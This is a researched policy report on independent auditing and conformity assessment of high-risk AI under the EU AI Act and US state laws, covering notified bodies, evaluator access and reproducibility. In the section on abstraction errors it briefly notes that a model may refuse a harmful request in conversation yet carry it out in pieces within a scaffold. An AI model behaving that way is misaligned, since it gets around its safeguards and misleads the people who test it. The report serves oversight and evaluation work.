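# Independent Assessment of High-Risk AI: Who May Assess, and What It Takes to Reproduce an Evaluation

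## What third-party assessment is, and which AI systems count as high-risk

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, by a person or organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. Outside checks are routine for consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, but they are rarer and less rigorous for AI (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some for AI, although no standard yet specifies what a rigorous AI audit involves (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026).

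The case for outside assessment starts from the control a developer has when it tests its own system. It chooses the tests, the version tested, the number of attempts at each task, the tools the system may use, and which results to publish. Even a team acting in good faith can run the test it knows best, drop the one that gave confusing numbers, and publish a flattering account without a false sentence in it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that in January 2024 developers did most evaluation of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. Brundage and colleagues add that a company racing its competitors to market has conflicting incentives when it judges whether its own product is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off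 early. Outside testers from the British and US governments have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

An outsider is not automatically a better judge, though. The developer knows the system far more thoroughly, and any tester will find it hard to build a test that measures what it is meant to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the people their systems affect. Most of the rules and experiments in this field are attempts to combine the developer's knowledge with the credibility that developers lack and outsiders tend to have.

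### First, second and third parties

Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a hiring tool that reads job applications and gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Employers use these scores to decide whom to interview.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies, classifies assessments by the assessor's stake in what is being assessed. If a vendor tests its own tool, the assessment is first-party. If an employer tests the tool before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the employer has a user's interest in it. If a laboratory tests the tool, the assessment is third-party, provided the laboratory is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool. An outside consultant's assessment is still first-party if the vendor controls the consultant's work.

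People who audit algorithms often define these terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classifies anyone working under contract to the company as a second party and only assessors with no contractual tie as third parties. This difference led to a dispute over a hiring tool made by pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examined the company's code and published the result, which pymetrics marketed as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

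From here on, "third party" has the wider sense of any assessor that is neither the developer nor a customer or user of the system, whether or not the developer pays it. Regulators therefore count as third parties, although ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among second parties because they represent users. The stricter sense would exclude assessors hired by the developer, and some laws rely on those assessors. The wider definition leaves open whether payment biases an assessor's judgement, which is an empirical question.

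The label also leaves much unclear about how independent an assessment was. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, suggests looking at who controls which systems the assessment covers, what questions the assessor may ask about them, and how much of the findings is made public. Control over publication mattered when HireVue, another company that screens candidates, commissioned an audit from an outside firm and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and outsiders had little means of checking that accusation without the report.

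### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

An *evaluation* is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a system does or how safe it is. An assessor might feed the hiring tool 2,000 applications, half from women and half from men, and find an average score of 0.52 for the women and 0.61 for the men. The difference, 0.09, is the tool's demographic parity gap, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

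gap = | average score of group 1 − average score of group 2 |

That is a measurement. It does not settle whether 0.09 is acceptable.

An *audit* checks a system, or a company's practices, against stated criteria and ends in a report. The criteria must be set before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what to look for. Suppose they require the gap to stay below 0.05 and the vendor to retest the tool after every update. The auditor runs the evaluation or checks someone else's, goes through the vendor's records, and reports that the tool fails the first criterion and the vendor meets the second. Audits often rely on evaluations, which is one reason people confuse the two. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no independent outside auditor and that their criteria varied widely. The review concluded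 that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits, but over 66% of them were concepts or proposals, so the finding may partly reflect how young the field is.

ISO/IEC defines *conformity assessment* broadly, as any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, which includes testing, certification and even accreditation. EU law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The term has this narrower meaning below. Where EU law requires an outside assessor for the procedure, that assessor is a *notified body*, an organization that a member state has designated for the job.

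*Certification* is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met. If the vendor issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. *Accreditation* applies to the assessor. An authority confirms that a laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work, such as testing hiring software for bias. Accreditation does not mean that the tools a laboratory tests have passed, and a tool can pass tests at a laboratory that has no accreditation. In the US, California law and federal proposals use the term *independent verification organization*, or IVO, for an AI assessor that government designates or licenses.

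Bogen notes that writers often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) interchangeably. A claim that a product "has been audited" therefore means little unless the reader knows who assessed it, what they examined and which criteria they used.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Proposals for outside assessment cover only some AI systems, so not every spam filter would need an assessor. Laws use two quite different methods to single out the systems that matter most.

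The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, regardless of how large or capable the underlying model is. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration among the high-risk areas. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk employment tools include those for recruiting and selecting candidates and for evaluating, promoting and dismissing workers. A simple scoring formula and a large language model can both be high-risk if an employer uses them to sift applicants.

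Recent US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, set thresholds for the size of the training run and of the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The act addresses catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident.

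The two categories are designed to overlap very little. If the hiring tool runs on a modest model from a small vendor, it is high-risk under EU law, but the Illinois act does not cover it. The Illinois act does cover a very large general-purpose model, regardless of how customers use it.

Each approach can miss high-risk systems. A list of uses has to anticipate them, which is hard for a model with so many possible uses. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, the model's capability, and a developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below the threshold. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, and they include any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

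### Testing a system and auditing a company

Classifying AI systems by use tends to lead to assessments of the product, while classifying them by developer leads to assessments of the company. The audit in the Illinois act, for example, checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework. Auditing compliance differs from measuring what a model does, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. The hiring-tool vendor could retest every update, log every complaint and deservedly pass an audit of its procedures, yet still sell a tool that marks women down because its standard test is too poor to detect the problem.

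The opposite mistake is to test one system well and draw conclusions about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe several routes to it:

- A developer has many models at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The assessor may have seen only the best-behaved one.
- The model stays the same but the product around it changes. Someone switches on a new tool or loosens a filter, and last month's result no longer applies.
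- Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in conversation and yet carry it out in pieces inside a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and software that let a model complete a task.
- The public interface may be well guarded while the stored model weights (the numbers that training produces, and which in effect are the model) are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

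They conclude that audits should cover the whole company. The argument is persuasive for frontier developers, since the worst harms at issue could come from a model that was never on sale. It is less persuasive for a vendor with one product, such as a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant mainly wants to know whether that tool is fair.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examining the technology and uses "assurance" for examining technology and processes together. Below, we use "audit" for both and specify whether a system or a company is being audited.

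### Getting the same result twice

If nobody else can check an assessment, the public has to trust the assessor instead of the developer. Checking can mean three things.

| Term | Who runs the test | With what | For the hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | The same assessor | The same set-up | The laboratory runs its 2,000 applications again and finds a gap of about 0.09 again |
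| Reproducibility | A different assessor | The original set-up and materials | A second laboratory gets the same applications, scoring script and version of the tool, and finds about 0.09 |
| Replicability | A different assessor | A test of its own | A second laboratory writes its own applications and also finds that the tool scores women lower |

Disciplines use these words differently, and some have reversed them. In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other research fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The table uses ACM's current definitions. In metrology, the science of measurement, "reproducibility" means agreement under changed conditions, which can include different operators and measuring systems, so it covers much of what the table calls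 replicability. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which sets out the older version, quotes the metrologists' definitions. It also sensibly notes that results need only agree within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, provided the differences don't change the main claims.

Separating the terms is useful because the failures have different causes. If the first laboratory cannot repeat its own result, the measurement is unstable. If a second laboratory cannot reproduce it, the description may have left something out, or the vendor may have since changed the tool. If the result reproduces but does not replicate, it probably depended on those particular 2,000 applications. A second laboratory that reuses a flawed set of applications will reproduce the flaw, so reproduction alone is a fairly weak test.

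### How much the assessor can see

With *black-box* access, the assessor submits inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. For the hiring tool, that means submitting applications and reading the scores. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. *White-box* access lets the assessor inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to see how it then behaves.

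Black-box access lets an assessor submit the same job application to a system a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) draws this contrast in arguing that black-box access should be the minimum. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that the minimum is not enough. An assessor with only black-box access finds only the failures that its chosen inputs trigger, and a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Companies resist deeper access, citing trade secrets and privacy, and Goyal and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved.

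Definitions of white-, grey- and black-box access also vary between authors. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and deployment records without the weights. Casper and colleagues put documents, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This is clearer, because an assessor can have extensive documentation but no access to the model, or the reverse.

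### Two questions and the evidence on them

This report covers who may assess a high-risk system and what an outside party needs to reproduce an evaluation. The first question is partly legal. Statutes set out who qualifies, who appoints the assessor and who may pay, but we cannot learn from them whether the assessor will stay honest. Researchers can use formal analysis to work out how an assessor who depends on the client's fees is likely to behave, and a field experiment to check whether real auditors behave that way. Industries and cities that already require outside audits provide a longer record, although they differ in many ways besides the audit rule.

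The plainest evidence on what it takes to reproduce an evaluation comes from attempts to rerun one, whether or not they got the same answer. Controlled experiments can vary the assessor's access while holding everything else fixed, and technical pilots can show whether a company can open a model to an outsider without losing control of it. Surveys and case reports are almost the only evidence on how outside evaluators and frontier developers deal with each other day to day. They need careful reading because the people describing an arrangement often depend on it.

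## What EU law requires: self-assessment, notified bodies and outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for most high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, but the company that built the system usually carries it out. An outside assessor is compulsory only for some biometric systems and for some AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside checks under their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

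### Who has to use an outside assessor

Under Article 43, the assessment procedure depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current consolidated text. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of sensitive use. For points 2 to 8, which include education, employment and law enforcement, the procedure is *internal control*, in which the *provider*, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, assesses the system without a notified body. Article 43 offers no alternative, so a vendor that wanted a notified body's certificate for its hiring tool could not get one under the Act, though it could still pay a laboratory for a private audit.

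For biometrics, which is point 1, the route depends on technical standards. European standards organisations write *harmonised standards* at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. If the standards organisations fail to deliver a standard, the Commission can write *common specifications* that have the same effect.

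A biometric provider that has applied the standards or specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if specifications exist but it has not applied them. If the reference to a standard carries a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

Until standards are published, every biometric provider needs a notified body, which has to judge the system against the general wording of the Act. Once they are published, a provider can follow them and do without the notified body. This rule makes more sense as a way to limit providers' discretion than as a way to send the most dangerous systems to an outsider. Publishing a standard doesn't make a face-recognition system any safer, but it gives the provider a precise specification to follow, which leaves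 less room to interpret the requirements in its own favour.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added to it. Section A of the Act's Annex I lists these laws, which cover products such as toys and medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work at Germany's national accreditation body, and they argue that the arrangement neglects risks specific to AI. An AI component counts as high-risk under this route only if the product law already requires third-party assessment of the product, and legislators created those product categories for other purposes. Even then, a manufacturer may assess its own product if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements.

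Section B of the same annex lists laws that stay largely outside the Act. These include vehicle laws, and Jacobs and colleagues note that no conformity assessment under the AI Act applies to vehicles. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
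| Biometric system, standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer, plus external evaluators if it has signed the Code of Practice | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

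### A hiring tool and a face-matching system

The vendor of the hiring tool might first look for an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. A tool whose scores decide who gets an interview is unlikely to qualify.

Under Annex VI, the vendor checks that its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, tests and corrects its products, complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible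 for compliance and which it must keep for ten years. After entering the tool in an EU database, it can start selling.

The documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated, signed test reports, but the Act sets no limit on the acceptable difference between groups. If the vendor found the 0.09 gap between men and women, it would decide for itself whether that was acceptable. Nobody outside the company would have to see the number before the tool went on sale, though national authorities can ask for the file later.

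Suppose another company sells a camera system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, so unless the standards are ready in time, the company must apply to a notified body under Annex VII. It may choose any body designated for that kind of system, but it must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. If the customer were a police force, the company could not choose its assessor, because a public market surveillance authority would do the assessment instead.

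The notified body assesses both the company and the system. It decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and it examines the technical documentation of the camera system. Annex VII gives it access in a fixed order:

1. **Documentation.** The file describes the design, the testing procedures and data, the metrics and the system's limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. It also contains the test logs.
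2. **Datasets.** The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only where relevant and only as far as its task requires. The access can be remote.
3. **Further tests by the provider.** The notified body can demand more evidence. If the file gave one overall rate of false matches, for example, it could require separate rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned faces.
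4. **Its own tests.** If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.
5. **The model.** The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters after a reasoned request, once it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and they have proved insufficient. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property continue to apply.

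On paper this is more than outside testers of AI usually get, but a notified body that is satisfied with the provider's tests never has to run its own. A certificate can therefore rest entirely on the provider's measurements, which a competent outsider has read but neither reproduced nor replicated.

A notified body must show that all other means of assessment were insufficient before it can look inside the model (white-box access). This is easy when the tests give contradictory results. It is much harder when a system passes every test but has a fault that only inspecting the model would reveal, because the notified body then has no grounds for the request.

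If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for a system on the Annex III list. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the provider, and can enter the premises and retest the system as part of an audit. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial, even for a system that keeps learning after sale.

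If the system fails the assessment, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also reports the refusal to its supervising authority and to other notified bodies, so a rejected provider would struggle to find another assessor unaware of the refusal.

Outsiders learn much less. The provider must file a scanned copy of the certificate when it registers the system, but the notified body's staff are bound by professional secrecy about nearly everything they see. To reproduce the stadium tests, a university laboratory would need the test data, the logs and the exact version of the system. All of these are in the file, but Annex VII does not entitle the laboratory to them.

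### How a firm becomes a notified body

Before a testing firm can issue its first certificate, it must be designated, which gives it the legal power to act as a notified body. It normally obtains accreditation first. Companies' announcements tend not to distinguish clearly between the two decisions.

A national accreditation body grants accreditation under Regulation 765/2008, a general EU law on product checks. Jacobs and colleagues describe a system in which private firms do the assessments, and a single public, non-profit body in each country assesses and monitors those firms. The firm then applies to its country's *notifying authority*. This authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who examine a firm may not decide on its application. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.

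The firm can submit other evidence of its competence instead of an accreditation certificate, but the other states and the Commission then have two months to object rather than two weeks.

A designation covers only particular kinds of AI. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these kinds, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). For example, AIB 0201 covers remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204 covers machine learning on images and video. A firm that wanted to assess the stadium system would presumably apply for designation under both.

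Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own operations. They also may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their judgement. The body needs permanent staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data, and enough in-house expertise to judge any subcontractor's work. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

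These rules are strict about ownership and side business, but they let the provider choose and pay its assessor. Jacobs and colleagues report that legal scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

Two international standards are relevant, although Articles 28 to 39 name neither. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for organisations that certify products, processes and services, and accreditation bodies commonly use it to assess product certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems, meaning how a company runs its AI work. An assessment under Annex VII requires both skills. A firm that could only audit management systems would be poorly equipped to decide whether the stadium cameras work. Under Article 32, a body that meets a harmonised standard for assessors is presumed to meet the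 matching parts of Article 31, but only if the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal. The same condition applies to the presumption for providers.

If a notified body stops meeting the requirements, the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can do so itself. The authority must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

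### Few assessors, one standard and later dates

It is unclear how many bodies have completed the last step, notification. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. Firms have announced accreditation rather than notification. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first to obtain accreditation for AI biometric systems under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards company, announced a temporary accreditation. Both accreditations came from the Dutch accreditation council and cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the only three kinds of Annex III system on the new list of codes. DEKRA describes itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments, but under Article 30 a firm may act as a notified body only after notification.

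Member states have been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for that step. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. In an undated notice, the testing company TÜV SÜD says designation procedures are still under way. Firms that assess medical devices have warned that delays in some countries are holding up their AI designations, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. These firms have an interest in faster approval, but their complaint is consistent with the other evidence.

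The standards are also late. In June 2026 two European standards organisations approved EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as the first European standard to support the Act. The organisations expected the Commission to publish a reference to the standard later that year. EN 18286 alone probably does not let biometric providers avoid assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43, their option to self-assess depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, whereas the quality management system falls under Article 17.

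The European Union's legislators justified the Omnibus by citing delays in standards and national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics, had been due to apply on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules on notified bodies were not postponed, so countries can keep designating these bodies in the meantime.

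An exemption for systems already on the market may matter as much as the dates. These systems fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply, and the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. If the stadium company sells its first system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without an assessment by a notified body. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. Companies selling other systems have an incentive to launch early and change little, but AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption before long.

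The Omnibus also tries to make more assessors available. A firm that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can make a single application where the product law provides for it. Notified bodies under the listed product laws may already assess AI in those products if their authority has checked certain aspects of their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before assessment of those products becomes compulsory. A backlog of applications in early 2028 would therefore come at a bad time.

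### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, needs no conformity assessment of its own. The Act places duties on its developer, with heavier ones for models that pose *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

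That commitment comes from the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. They describe the Code as voluntary in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

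The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, with two exemptions. A developer is exempt if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

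Both exemptions are reasonable in some cases, but either could be used so broadly that the requirement for outside evaluation has little effect. One avoids repeating a full outside evaluation for a minor update to a model. But it relies on a comparison based partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores can still differ in ways the benchmarks do not measure. Those differences are much of what an outside evaluator would look for. The exemption for developers that find nobody qualified is reasonable because good evaluators are scarce. But it could also excuse a developer that started looking late or offered terms no serious evaluator would accept, so its effect depends heavily on how closely the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, examines the search.

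An external evaluator under the Code also differs from a notified body. The developer appoints it, and no notifying authority has to designate it first. It issues no certificate, and a bad result does not by itself keep the model off the market.

The Commission can act when the developer's own arrangements fall short. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 of the Act allows it to appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and to request access to the model, including its source code. It will probably need the experts' help, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with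 a 36-person team*).

The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over many AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can order the company to provide access and explanations, and can appoint independent external experts and auditors. (Such platforms already undergo yearly outside audits under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

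If one of these systems needs a third-party conformity assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can be removed immediately for poor work. The provider still pays the notified body directly but does not control its appointment. This is the only case in the Act's scheme for private assessors where the company under assessment does not hire its own assessor.

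### The case for self-assessment

The practical argument for letting most providers assess themselves is that there are too few competent assessors. Notified bodies have taken years to prepare for three kinds of biometric system. If every hiring tool, exam-marking program and credit-scoring model also needed a certificate by December 2027, some vendors would lose sales while they waited, or notified bodies would work carelessly to keep up. Small vendors would find the fees hardest to bear. The preamble to the AI Act similarly explains that legislators limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase, because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, where the risks are different.

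The vendor also knows its tool better than an outsider does, and a notified body with no detailed standard to apply may do little more than reread the vendor's file. A self-assessing vendor still has to sign the declaration, keep the evidence and answer to the authorities if the tool does not comply.

The counterargument is that the vendor of a hiring system picks the metric, the test data and the threshold, and then certifies that those choices were appropriate. Enforcement after the fact is a weak substitute for independent assessment, because rejected applicants see only their own decisions and cannot detect a gap of 0.09 across thousands of applicants. Someone else has to suspect a problem before an authority will ask for the file.

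The rule is also partly responsible for the shortage of assessors. A testing firm has little reason to hire experts in employment discrimination when Article 43 does not require outside assessment of hiring tools. Extending the requirement to a few more uses at a time, with long notice, would give firms a reason to hire without creating more work than they could handle. This argument seems stronger than the opposing one for hiring tools, where testing is fairly cheap and the harm is hard for any individual to see. It is less convincing for uses where nobody yet agrees on what to measure.

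Article 43(6) allows the Commission to make such an extension by bringing any of the remaining listed uses under Annex VII, in whole or in part. This does not take a new act of Parliament and Council, although either institution can object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Notified bodies are unlikely to build that capacity before there is demand for it. The Commission will learn little about internal control from the files of self-assessing vendors, since a vendor that missed a fault will not have recorded it. It could find out directly by having a notified body assess a random sample of self-assessed systems and counting the disagreements, but Article 43 does not require anyone to do that.

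## What US state laws and federal proposals require

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but it has no procedure for approving the auditors. California will register AI auditors and designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs), yet neither of its new laws requires a company to hire one. Two federal proposals would each require audits and license assessors, but neither had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

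The Illinois audit rules and their federal counterparts apply only to developers of the largest models and cover only catastrophic risk. California's rules for auditors have no size threshold, so they could apply to someone who audits the hiring tool.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Laws in California and New York already required large frontier developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois adopted similar rules and added an audit requirement, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the Illinois bill's main distinguishing feature.

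Section 10(d) of Illinois Public Act 104-0538 requires large frontier developers to be audited. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm that has brought in such people could qualify, and so could a small safety laboratory. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice.

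The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor paid a fixed fee may still want the developer to hire it again. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer plainly count, but it is less clear whether a lucrative consulting contract for other work would. The act has no rule about auditors who used to work for the developer or hope to soon, although the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

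The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. But the developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials. Under a strict developer, the auditor could leave with very little, and a second auditor would struggle to reproduce the work.

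The word "materials" could also cause disputes, because the act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs both, and the developer could reply that documents are enough to check compliance.

At the end, the auditor writes a report that must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
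- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real responsibility for them;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed those conflicts;
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If those officials request access to the report, they also receive a redacted version. The developer decides what to redact but must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows.

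The full report therefore stays with the developer, which must keep it while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by state officials from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, perhaps during an investigation, but section 10 does not entitle officials to them.

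### Checking compliance without testing the model

The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which requires the developer to write a framework, follow it and review it every year. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to test a model to check any of this.

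Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test a model on 200 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and to delay the release if the model answers more than half correctly. The developer gives the model one attempt at each question and no search tool, and the model gets 80 right (40%). The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, that the responsible executive reviewed the result, and that the published summary matches the records, and then reports substantial compliance.

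With ten attempts and a search tool, the same model might have answered 130 questions (65%) correctly, well over the developer's limit. The auditor's conclusion would still be right, because the framework did not specify the number of attempts or the tools.

Some outside testing may still happen. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and the transparency reports must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer decides how much to involve them. An auditor who doubted a safety claim might also want to test the model before accepting that the claim was not misleading, but section 10(d) does not require this.

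The developer also writes most of the criteria for its own audit. The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, from cybersecurity to internal use, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only about 0.2% of annual revenue, but the fine and the publicity still give a developer some reason to avoid precise promises that an auditor could find it had broken.

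The audit is still worth having, because an outsider with access to the records could catch a developer that skipped a promised test or published a number that its logs do not support. But companies will be tempted to advertise a pass as proof that their models are safe.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the sale of audits, and SB 813 creates an optional designation for assessors with proven expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

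CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" around an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law. A laboratory that reviewed how the hiring-tool vendor ensures compliance with California's discrimination law would probably have to register. If it only ran its 2,000 applications and measured the gap of 0.09, it might not have to, because it would not be assessing the vendor's controls. An audit that covered only the Illinois act would probably fall outside the definition, since auditors register by listing the California laws under which they work.

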